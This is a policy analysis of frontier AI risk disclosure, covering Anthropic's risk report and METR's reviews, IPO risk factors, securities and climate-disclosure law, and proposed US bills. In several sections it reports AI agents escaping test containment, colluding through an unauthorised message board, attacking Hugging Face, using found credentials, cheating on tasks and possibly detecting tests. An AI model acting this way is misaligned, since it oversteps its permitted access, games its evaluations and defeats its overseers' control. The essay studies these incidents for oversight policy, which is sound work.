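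The August report covers eight pathways to harm, which Mowshowitz sets out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical reading. In two of them, a model undermines safety research, either by doing generally poor work or by sabotaging particular projects. In another two, it plants hidden weaknesses in code or corrupts training data so that future models are misaligned too. It could also copy itself to computers outside the company, or keep running inside the company without permission. In the last two, it interferes with research at other AI developers or with the decisions of major governments.

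Anthropic calls a model's reasoning misaligned if it could affect what the model does and if a fully informed, reasonable person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's stated principles. The company then divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each part:

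risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This has the same structure as the misuse calculation, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mostly uses words instead of numbers. The report describes severe, widespread misalignment as "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it has. Two readers could both think they agree with Anthropic while interpreting these phrases differently. One might take them to mean 1% and 70%, which leaves a 0.3% chance of misalignment that safeguards don't contain. The other might take them to mean 5% and 50%, which leaves 2.5%, about eight times as much.

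The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm in secret, because they are bad at planning without visible reasoning and at disguising their actions. According to Mowshowitz, the company concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. One hidden ability could defeat several safeguards at once, so multiplying small probabilities together would make the total risk look much too small.

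Anthropic also claims that its list of threats is sufficient, which Mowshowitz disputes most directly. The company chose the eight dangers it prepared for, so its success against them is weak evidence that it could handle others. The evidence would be stronger if the company had tested its defences against dangers it had not prepared for. A regulator could supply such dangers, much as the UK insurance supervisor did by revealing its scenario in stages.

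Mowshowitz nevertheless agrees that current risk is low and thinks the report contains much new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to release. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, including that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly as models grow. But it assesses only existing models, including an unreleased one it calls Model 2. It doesn't have to work through what would happen if a later model had the hidden abilities that Model 2 seems to lack, which a scenario report would naturally cover.

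### METR's verdict on the claim of low risk

METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

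The last criticism is serious because passing a test that would miss a dangerous model provides little reassurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. If a test catches nine out of ten such models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1%. If it catches only one in ten, a clean result reduces the chance only to about 9%. Tests could miss more dangerous models if those models can detect when they are being tested. METR (2026) had already raised this concern in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage.

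Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The internal version included examples that the public one left out, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding those examples may have been justified, but it gave the public too favourable an impression of that monitoring.

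METR's May review of Anthropic's earlier claims about automated research had a similar outcome. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, such as its own tests of the model. An outside reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion without accepting its argument, so a disclosure rule should have reviewers assess the two separately.

An argument based on limited capabilities also stops working as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had relied on limited capabilities too, nine months before the August assessment. A developer that calls a model safe mainly because the model can't carry out an attack should state which abilities would make an attack possible, how it tests for them, and what safety argument it would then use instead.

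### Whether anyone had described the July 2026 incident

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which gives a rare chance to test what earlier documents had anticipated. METR investigated the incident in August and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was probably to learn how OpenAI was scoring them, not to find the test answers.

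Two months earlier, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the closely related risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents operate without their company's permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an analysis of the report, METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them hard to shut down. According to the same analysis, 16% of agents' successes on hard tasks had involved cheating.

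Anthropic attributed the incidents involving its own models partly to poor security and partly to two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that the company had described both problems in earlier system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models.

So readers of these documents knew that agents sometimes cheated and might start operating without permission. It is much harder to infer from this a scenario in which agents break out of a hacking test and attack an outside company to improve their results. Anthropic's eight pathways, most of which it had used before, don't include that sequence. The closest ones involve a model escaping to operate on its own or undermining another AI developer's research. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's threat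 model focuses on deliberate harm, whereas most of the harm at OpenAI was a side effect of something else the agents were doing.

A developer could have written a useful scenario about a simple failure, such as a test environment mistakenly connected to the internet, and asked how soon it would notice. This would not have required predicting the agents' motives. Anthropic took months to notice such failures. After the events at OpenAI, it searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. That search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident from January. In all four, an outside partner's test environment had given the model internet access even though the model had been told it had none.

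As Mowshowitz points out, this history weakens the argument that Anthropic would quickly notice a model behaving dangerously. It also gives developers better material for scenarios than they had a year ago. METR's president argued in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems doing. A regulator could require every developer to analyse the other developers' incidents as if they had happened on its own systems. Each developer would have to state which of its controls would have stopped the agents and how it knows.

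### What could be specific and what would be fantasy

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Could be specific in public | AI's measured effect on people's success, with its range; how many dangerous requests filters stop in tests | Past incidents; how long staff took to notice and stop them; which new abilities would undermine the safety argument |
| Should go only to a regulator or trusted experts | Requests that get past filters; which steps still stop most attackers | Unfixed security weaknesses; details of monitoring that a model could exploit |
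| Likely to be fantasy | A precise number of attacks or deaths a year | A confident plan for recovering a model that has copied itself elsewhere |

Developers could usually publish more about loss of control than about misuse, because an account of how a model misbehaved in a test is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of this evidence as possible. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks checking those claims is less urgent than producing better evidence.

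Published evidence would let companies copy one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and commercial reasons. It would also help scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from fast development, to argue for stricter standards and judge whether an outside evaluator did a good job. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. In its own report on the Hugging Face incident, METR explained its methods but left out the prompts and code it used.

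Monitoring is the main exception to greater openness. AI models learn from public text, so a detailed description of what a company's monitors look for could end up in the training data of the models they monitor. The company could publish how often its monitors catch planted examples of bad behaviour and give the examples only to a regulator.

Regulators could check much of a loss-of-control scenario with a drill. They might pick one of a developer's internal AI agents and time how long staff take to list everything it can reach and shut it down. They could also arrange a harmless breach without warning the monitoring team. The results would be as concrete as an inventory of an oil company's dispersant, and the developer could publish the times without revealing how its controls work.

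Drills can't show what would happen after a capable model copied itself to computers that the company doesn't control. Anthropic argues that it would probably prevent catastrophic harm even from irreversible threats such as this. Mowshowitz isn't convinced that the company could reliably stop future models from escaping, or limit the damage if one did. Nobody has tested a recovery plan for this situation, so a detailed and confident one would be what Clarke calls a fantasy document. It would be more useful for a developer to admit that it might have no way to switch off the copies, and to name the cloud companies and government agencies it would have to ask for help.

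## What investors could learn from the reports

A developer's investors, like its regulator, would want to know if the developer thought it might be unable to switch off escaped copies of its model. Anthropic had to decide how frankly to describe such dangers when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. US law requires a company doing this to publish a prospectus that describes its main risks. Anthropic's risk section took up 93 of 335 pages, as Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). No rule required the company to analyse scenarios, so the prospectus indicates what investors get without one.

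### Anthropic's risk factors

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to a chart in Mills's *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). But length is weak evidence of candour. The quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and Jay Ritter, a professor who studies IPOs, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

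More unusually, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The table draws on passages quoted by Ortutay, ABC News (*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026) and Nolan (*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What a scenario report could add |
|---|---|---|
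| Rapid development | Its models could improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place | The rate at which safeguards would be late, and the cost of waiting for them |
| Misuse | Its best models could give meaningful help to people developing biological or chemical weapons | How much they help, and how often safeguards fail |
| Autonomy | AI systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention | Who would notice, and what the company could still switch off |
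| Internal use | Its models write a large and growing share of its code, and misaligned ones could undermine its safety research | The share, and which checks people still carry out |
| Insurance | The whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident | The company's own cover, and the loss it would bear itself |

None of the quoted passages gives a likelihood or a sum of money. Anthropic wrote that developing too fast "could adversely affect our business", which would be equally true of OpenAI. The warning about autonomy is just as general. The misuse passage is somewhat more informative, because a company with weaker models could not truthfully say its models had demonstrated such abilities.

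Anthropic was most specific about past events. In a passage too specific for a rival to have copied, it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information.

In an amendment on 2 November, the company also warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Eight days later it announced that it had met it. Investors therefore learned about a named threshold shortly before the company reached it, which is more than most risk factors offer, but they would still have needed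 to know what crossing it would cost.

Anthropic had already published graded judgements of likelihood in its August risk report, where it called catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models "unlikely compared with internal usage". An investor could get rough likelihoods from the risk report and possible business consequences from the prospectus, but would have to connect the two without the company's help.

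### A dispute about candour

Mills called the prospectus "unusually candid" and its risk factors the wildest in IPO history. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought instead that Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot". He thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated problems with its models' alignment as mostly ordinary.

The wording supports Mowshowitz's point about the passive voice. The central passage begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", which leaves open whether the company's leaders share the concerns. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, who runs the company, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which a reader would not guess from that sentence alone.

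The filing is franker than other prospectuses but more restrained than what Anthropic's own leaders and researchers have said, and the two readings differ mainly in which comparison they are based on. The comparison with those statements is more useful to an investor who wants to know what management expects.

Before Anthropic's filing, the website The State of AI predicted that lawyers would settle on a "translation" of extinction risk into financial terms, because securities law is based on the assumption that the worst outcome for an investor is financial. Anthropic does this in much of the filing, describing a danger to humanity and then explaining that it could hurt the company's reputation, customers or results.

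### How securities law shapes the text

A company selling shares in the US must disclose facts that are material to investors. The Supreme Court ruled in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so an unlikely catastrophe can be material. But the risk-factor rules do not require the company to publish its estimate of either.

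Liability for an IPO is unusually strict. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover losses if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material misstatement or omission, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The law caps damages at the offering price, but the 825 million shares covered by Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) would still have cost buyers about $68 billion at the final price of $83.

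The statutory safe harbour, which protects many forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, does not apply to initial public offerings. Courts may still protect a forecast that comes with specific warnings, but the company is less certain to win. Lawyers usually prefer general warnings to figures that a plaintiff could compare with internal documents, and an IPO therefore strengthens that preference.

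The law is tougher on companies that describe a past event as a future possibility. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. It paid $100 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue a similar claim. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on the claim. The same appeals court had earlier allowed a claim against Alphabet over a privacy flaw that the company had found but not disclosed.

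These cases help explain why Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again" be circumvented. They also help explain why the filing is more specific about the past than the future, since a company can be punished for hiding an incident but has little to gain from publishing the probability of a future one.

The SEC has tried to make risk sections more informative. Since 2020 it has required companies to put risks that could apply to any business under a separate heading at the end, and to add a short summary if the section exceeds 15 pages. Neither rule requires a company to work out what would happen if one of the risks occurred.

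### What other AI companies told investors

SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, published its prospectus in May. Risk factors took up 38 of the prospectus's more than 250 pages, although SpaceX presented itself largely as an AI investment. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that SpaceX attributed 93% of its potential market to AI.

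SpaceX's warnings were shorter than Anthropic's but in places more concrete. According to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026), SpaceX named the EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York as sources of regulatory risk. It also named the "Spicy Mode" of its chatbot Grok, which could generate explicit or non-consensual content. Satter, Wang and Dastin found a warning that regulators could shut the company out of some markets, "which has occurred in the past".

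*SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that by December SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could come from complaints about Grok's sexualised images. Accounting rules require a company to record such a loss once it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. No similar rule applies to a loss of control that has not happened, so this figure does not mean SpaceX would be as precise about that risk.

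Alphabet, which owns Google, has warned investors since its 2018 annual report that AI products can raise ethical, technological and legal challenges and damage its brands. Almost any company that sells AI could give that warning. OpenAI will be a better comparison with Anthropic. It filed for an IPO in the same fortnight as Anthropic's first, confidential filing (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). If the two companies describe the same dangers in nearly the same words, investors will learn little about which is better prepared.

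### What the share price can and cannot show

Investors who read Anthropic's warnings still bought the shares. The $83 offering price was above the expected range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares opened 34% higher the next day, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

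This does not prove that investors ignored the risk factors, because investors can believe there is serious danger and still pay a high price if the possible gains are large enough. Suppose a buyer thought the company would be worth $2 trillion if all went well but saw a 20% chance that the shares would become worthless. The buyer would value the company at $1.6 trillion, which is still more than the IPO price.

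No one can measure how investors reacted to the news about the threshold for AI-accelerated research either, because the shares were not yet trading. They may have welcomed it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. A disclosure that alarms regulators can please shareholders, so a rising share price would not show that the disclosure was reassuring about safety.

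### Whether investors use climate disclosures

Climate reporting has a longer record. Ilhan, Krueger and colleagues (2023) surveyed professional investors for *Climate Risk Disclosure and Institutional Investors*. About half rated climate risk reporting as important as financial reporting, and more than a quarter rated it more important. People who care about climate are probably more likely to answer such a survey, and they give up nothing by praising disclosure.

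The same study also looked at behaviour and found that companies with more climate-conscious institutional owners tended to disclose more. Such investors might simply prefer companies that already disclose, so the researchers examined what happened after a French law increased French institutions' own need for climate information. Companies those institutions held shares in improved their disclosure, which is better evidence that investors wanted it.

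Share prices also seem to respond to some climate information. In *Firm-Value Effects of Carbon Emissions and Carbon Disclosures* (2014), Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz studied large US companies between 2006 and 2008. A company's market value was about $212,000 lower for each additional thousand tonnes of emissions. But companies that disclosed their emissions were worth more than similar companies that did not, by about $2.3 billion at the median. The researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups, but disclosure was voluntary, and better-run companies may still have been more willing to disclose.

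*The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger design. It compared companies before and after their countries required environmental and social reporting with companies in countries that had not yet required it. Shares became easier to trade where reporting was mandatory, which usually means that buyers and sellers worry less that the other side knows more. The effect was strongest where governments imposed the requirement and did not let companies opt out by explaining why.

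None of these studies measures the effect of scenario analysis on its own. Investors can compare emissions figures across companies, whereas a resilience disclosure is often a page of text. The evidence for requiring companies to disclose comparable facts is much stronger than the evidence for requiring narrative. The 2009 bank stress test fits this pattern, since investors got new information mainly from its figures.

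### A scenario that investors could price

A frontier developer could give investors comparable facts by estimating what a delay would cost. Rijo reports that Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. If its next model turned out to be too dangerous to sell for three months, and the company lost 20% of its revenue, or $3.4 billion, as customers moved to a rival, its operating loss for the quarter would grow to about $4 billion, assuming costs stayed the same.

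Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds before the IPO at $131 billion. Judging by that figure alone, the company could survive many such quarters. But by early November it had committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing, which would be about $45 billion a year if spread evenly. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and Anthropic warned that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on other agreements.

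Investors would want to know how much the company would have to pay during a delay and how much of its computing power it could resell or use for safety work. Regulators would want to know this too, because a developer that can't afford to wait three months is less likely to keep a promise to wait.

### The harm that shareholders do not bear

Investors have much less reason to care about the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $10 billion. Because shareholders have limited liability, they can lose what their shares are worth but don't owe the company's remaining debts, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion.

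Now suppose the company could remove the danger by spending $2 billion on safeguards.

| | Society as a whole | The company's shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm occurs | $10 trillion | At most $1 trillion |
| Expected loss at 0.1% | $10 billion | At most $1 billion |
| Net result of spending $2 billion to remove the risk | Gain of $8 billion | Loss of at least $1 billion |

A perfectly informed shareholder who cared only about this investment would vote against the safeguards, and better disclosure would not change that vote. The expected loss is also only 0.1% of the company's value, which an investor could easily overlook in a share that rose 34% on its first morning of trading.

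Large pension and index funds have a broader interest because they own shares in nearly every listed company. If $4 trillion of the harm fell on other listed companies, a fund that owned 1% of the market could lose $10 billion on the developer and $40 billion on its other shares. Its expected loss would be $50 million, five times its expected loss on the developer alone. Such a fund might support the safeguards, though its calculation would leave out deaths and other harms that don't reduce share prices.

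Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, makes the same complaint about the actual prospectus. He finds that it covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. His register of 103 AI risks includes harms that matter little to shareholders, such as those to people wrongly flagged by a Dutch fraud algorithm. In the prospectus, Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills.

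### How some of the harm returns to the company

The usual reply is that courts, insurers and regulators make companies pay for harm to others, so that harm becomes a risk for shareholders. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). If the state wins substantial damages, investors in every frontier developer will have more reason to ask how their company contains the models it is testing.

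Lawsuits work best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage and courts would make the developer pay all of it. The expected loss is $1 billion for both society and shareholders, so protecting investors also protects the public. With the $10 trillion harm, full liability can raise the shareholders' expected loss only to the $1 billion limit, and victims bear the other $9 billion of expected loss.

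Even for smaller harms, a plaintiff has to show what the company did wrong and that this caused the damage. Tech Policy Press reported that eight US states sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's alleged effects on users, including children. Investors can compare such cases with earlier settlements over consumer products, but they have no such settlements to compare with an attack on a power grid in which a criminal used several companies' models.

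An insurer could provide some of the scrutiny that shareholders have no reason to provide. It would want to examine the company's scenarios before setting a premium, and it could charge more for weak safeguards. But an insurer also limits how much it will pay, and Anthropic's warning about the insurance industry's capacity suggests that insurance would cover least where public losses most exceed private ones.

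Regulation can cost a company more than the people it harms could claim in compensation. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any developer could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". Its shareholders therefore have a financial interest in its rivals' safety, and a scenario in which a competitor causes such an incident would be relevant to them. How relevant it is depends on whether they expect governments to act.

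All three mechanisms strengthen the case for telling investors about AI risks, but they don't make investors a substitute for a regulator.

### Proposals for annual reports

Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm its products could do to other people. Anthropic would have to state in it who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. A reader could ask the company to prove these facts.

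Anthropic's legal form provides some basis for the idea. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with its public purpose. Delaware law also requires it to report periodically to shareholders on how it has served those interests. Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort more than results. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so the people who bear the harm can't use it to demand better information. Developers that are ordinary corporations don't have this duty.

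Proposals for all listed companies have been more modest. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, was sceptical of new AI-specific rules and argued that existing principles covered the subject. The recommendation was designed mainly for companies that use AI. A frontier developer could satisfy it by naming a board committee and describing its products, without analysing any catastrophic scenarios.

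Some investors have asked for more than the law requires. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, about 37% of votes supported a proposal from the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed, but its support extended well beyond a few campaigners.

Annual reports would be more practical than a prospectus for disclosing a developer's scenarios. The safe harbour for forecasts excludes IPOs but generally covers annual reports, apart from their financial statements. Anthropic will probably file its first annual report in early 2027. In it, the company could estimate the cost of a three-month delay, with better legal protection than it had in October. Investors could then compare that estimate with the one in the next year's report.

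## Forms the duty could take, and the law that limits them

Shareholders would benefit from knowing what a three-month delay would cost, but a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. To protect them, a government could rely on existing law, require developers to publish scenarios of their own choosing, set the scenarios itself and receive the answers confidentially, or control the models directly. No bill before Congress appears to require scenario reports specifically, so the second and third options are based on climate reporting and bank supervision. The US Constitution also limits what a government can make a company say, and a November 2026 court ruling showed that this limit can block scenario reports.

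### No new duty

The case against a new duty comes from disputes over similar ones. Opponents of California's climate disclosure laws argued that the laws would impose massive costs on businesses (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). One of those laws covers about 2,675 companies (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). An AI duty would cover a handful of very large companies, so the cost argument against it is weaker.

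xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. The company contends that disclosure would destroy the value of its trade secrets and that the public would find the information largely unintelligible and uninteresting (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*). OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries, which suggests they thought the harm was tolerable.

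The objection that disclosure produces empty paperwork comes mainly from scholars such as Ben-Shahar and Schneider. It is harder to dismiss than the objection about cost, because climate filings provide many examples of such paperwork.

Other opponents object to particular plans. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called a November 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive "regulatory capture". That proposal went far beyond disclosure. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal AI law could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws. Londono is arguing against overlapping duties, and could consistently accept a single national one.

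### Public reports on scenarios the developer chooses

This option would copy the climate standard IFRS S2. Under the closest AI proposals, developers would publish their safety policies and risk assessments, but would not be asked how well those policies would work in a given future scenario.

In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed that the largest developers publish a framework for managing severe risks and a summary of their tests for each model. The company wanted the government to avoid detailed technical rules because evaluation methods go out of date within months. California's SB 53 largely follows this approach.

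Members of Congress have proposed national versions, including the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026 with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists requirements including risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Franklin said the bill would leave startups alone and cover only the handful of companies building the most powerful models.

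In September, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford proposed a disclosure law for certain AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce it (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). That information would improve any scenario about a jump in AI capabilities.

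Public reports would let rivals' staff, academics and journalists look for weak reasoning, and these readers outnumber the people a regulator could hire. But publication would not remove any of the causes of generic text, such as mild scenarios and the fear of lawsuits.

### Scenarios set by a supervisor

Under the third option, a regulator would give every developer the same scenario, receive the answers in confidence and publish a summary. Financial supervisors already do roughly this. No legislator or company appears to have proposed it for frontier AI, but Kolt and colleagues want developers to report sensitive information to governments in confidence. Hattingh thinks disclosure to a regulator might meet some of the public's interest in AI companies' secrets.

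A shared scenario would make developers' answers comparable, as it does in banking. But the public would have to trust a regulator it can't check, and the regulator would need people who can write a demanding scenario about technology that developers understand better than the regulator does.

### Direct powers

Many safety advocates think disclosure of any kind is too weak. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They asked for standards set by the government rather than by companies, and for mandatory, independent audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore supports both disclosure and direct powers.

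As of early December 2026, three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Who tests the models | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
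| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards; limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for harm that models do to third parties |

A scenario report could help officials use some of these powers. Under the SAFE AI Act, the federal testing centre CAISI could make a company specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", but CAISI would need a basis for judging those bounds. In the earlier worked example, the developer could protect its next model in time only if the model's time horizon doubled no faster than every 2.7 months, so that rate would be a sensible starting point.

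Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but would have to use them without the information the rest of the law was meant to produce.

A separate Senate draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws and that the negotiators had not published a text.

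Anthropic's position has changed considerably since its 2025 plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but opposed a general pause. In October, Politico had published a weaker, confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic promised to rewrite the bill's passage on overriding state laws.

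On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a different approach, in which AI companies would agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. A company could hardly show that without analysing what a system beyond the limit might do, so the plan would require something close to a scenario report.

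A government with direct power to stop a model doesn't depend on the developer reacting well to its own analysis. But direct powers also carry more risk if officials are wrong. A mistaken order could keep a safe and useful model off the market for months, whereas a badly judged scenario would mostly waste staff time.

### How a court blocked California's climate-risk reports

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that US courts use for laws that compel disclosure:

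- **Strict scrutiny:** the government must have a compelling interest and use narrowly tailored means. Few laws survive.
- **Intermediate scrutiny:** for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test:** the government may require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive.

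Whether a court upholds a disclosure law therefore depends heavily on which test the judges choose. Two California climate laws received different treatment in the same case. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261, which builds on the TCFD recommendations, requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years.

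On 9 November 2026, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The panel saw these reports as factual commercial speech. It found all of SB 261 likely unconstitutional, writing that the law "requires companies to answer a speculative and contested policy question" (quoted in WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026).

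Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that SB 261 requires companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategies. The court regarded these as subjective judgements on a politically contested subject. It applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

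This is a serious problem for scenario reports, because scenario analysis consists of predicting conditions and judging a strategy against them. But the judges decided only that the challengers were likely to win, and the trial court has yet to decide the merits. The ruling also has no effect on the EU.

The Ninth Circuit had taken a similar view in an earlier case, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California's AB 587 required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the state on how they moderated content. The court held that the social media company X was likely to succeed in challenging at least the reporting requirement, and it reversed a lower court's refusal to block the law. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the panel suggested that a state could make companies disclose their existing policies, but that California had gone further by making them report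 on categories the state had chosen, such as hate speech and misinformation.

An opinion did not become commercial speech when a company wrote it into a policy, according to the ruling quoted in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* on Eric Goldman's blog. An AI developer could make a similar argument about its opinion on how likely its models are to escape control.

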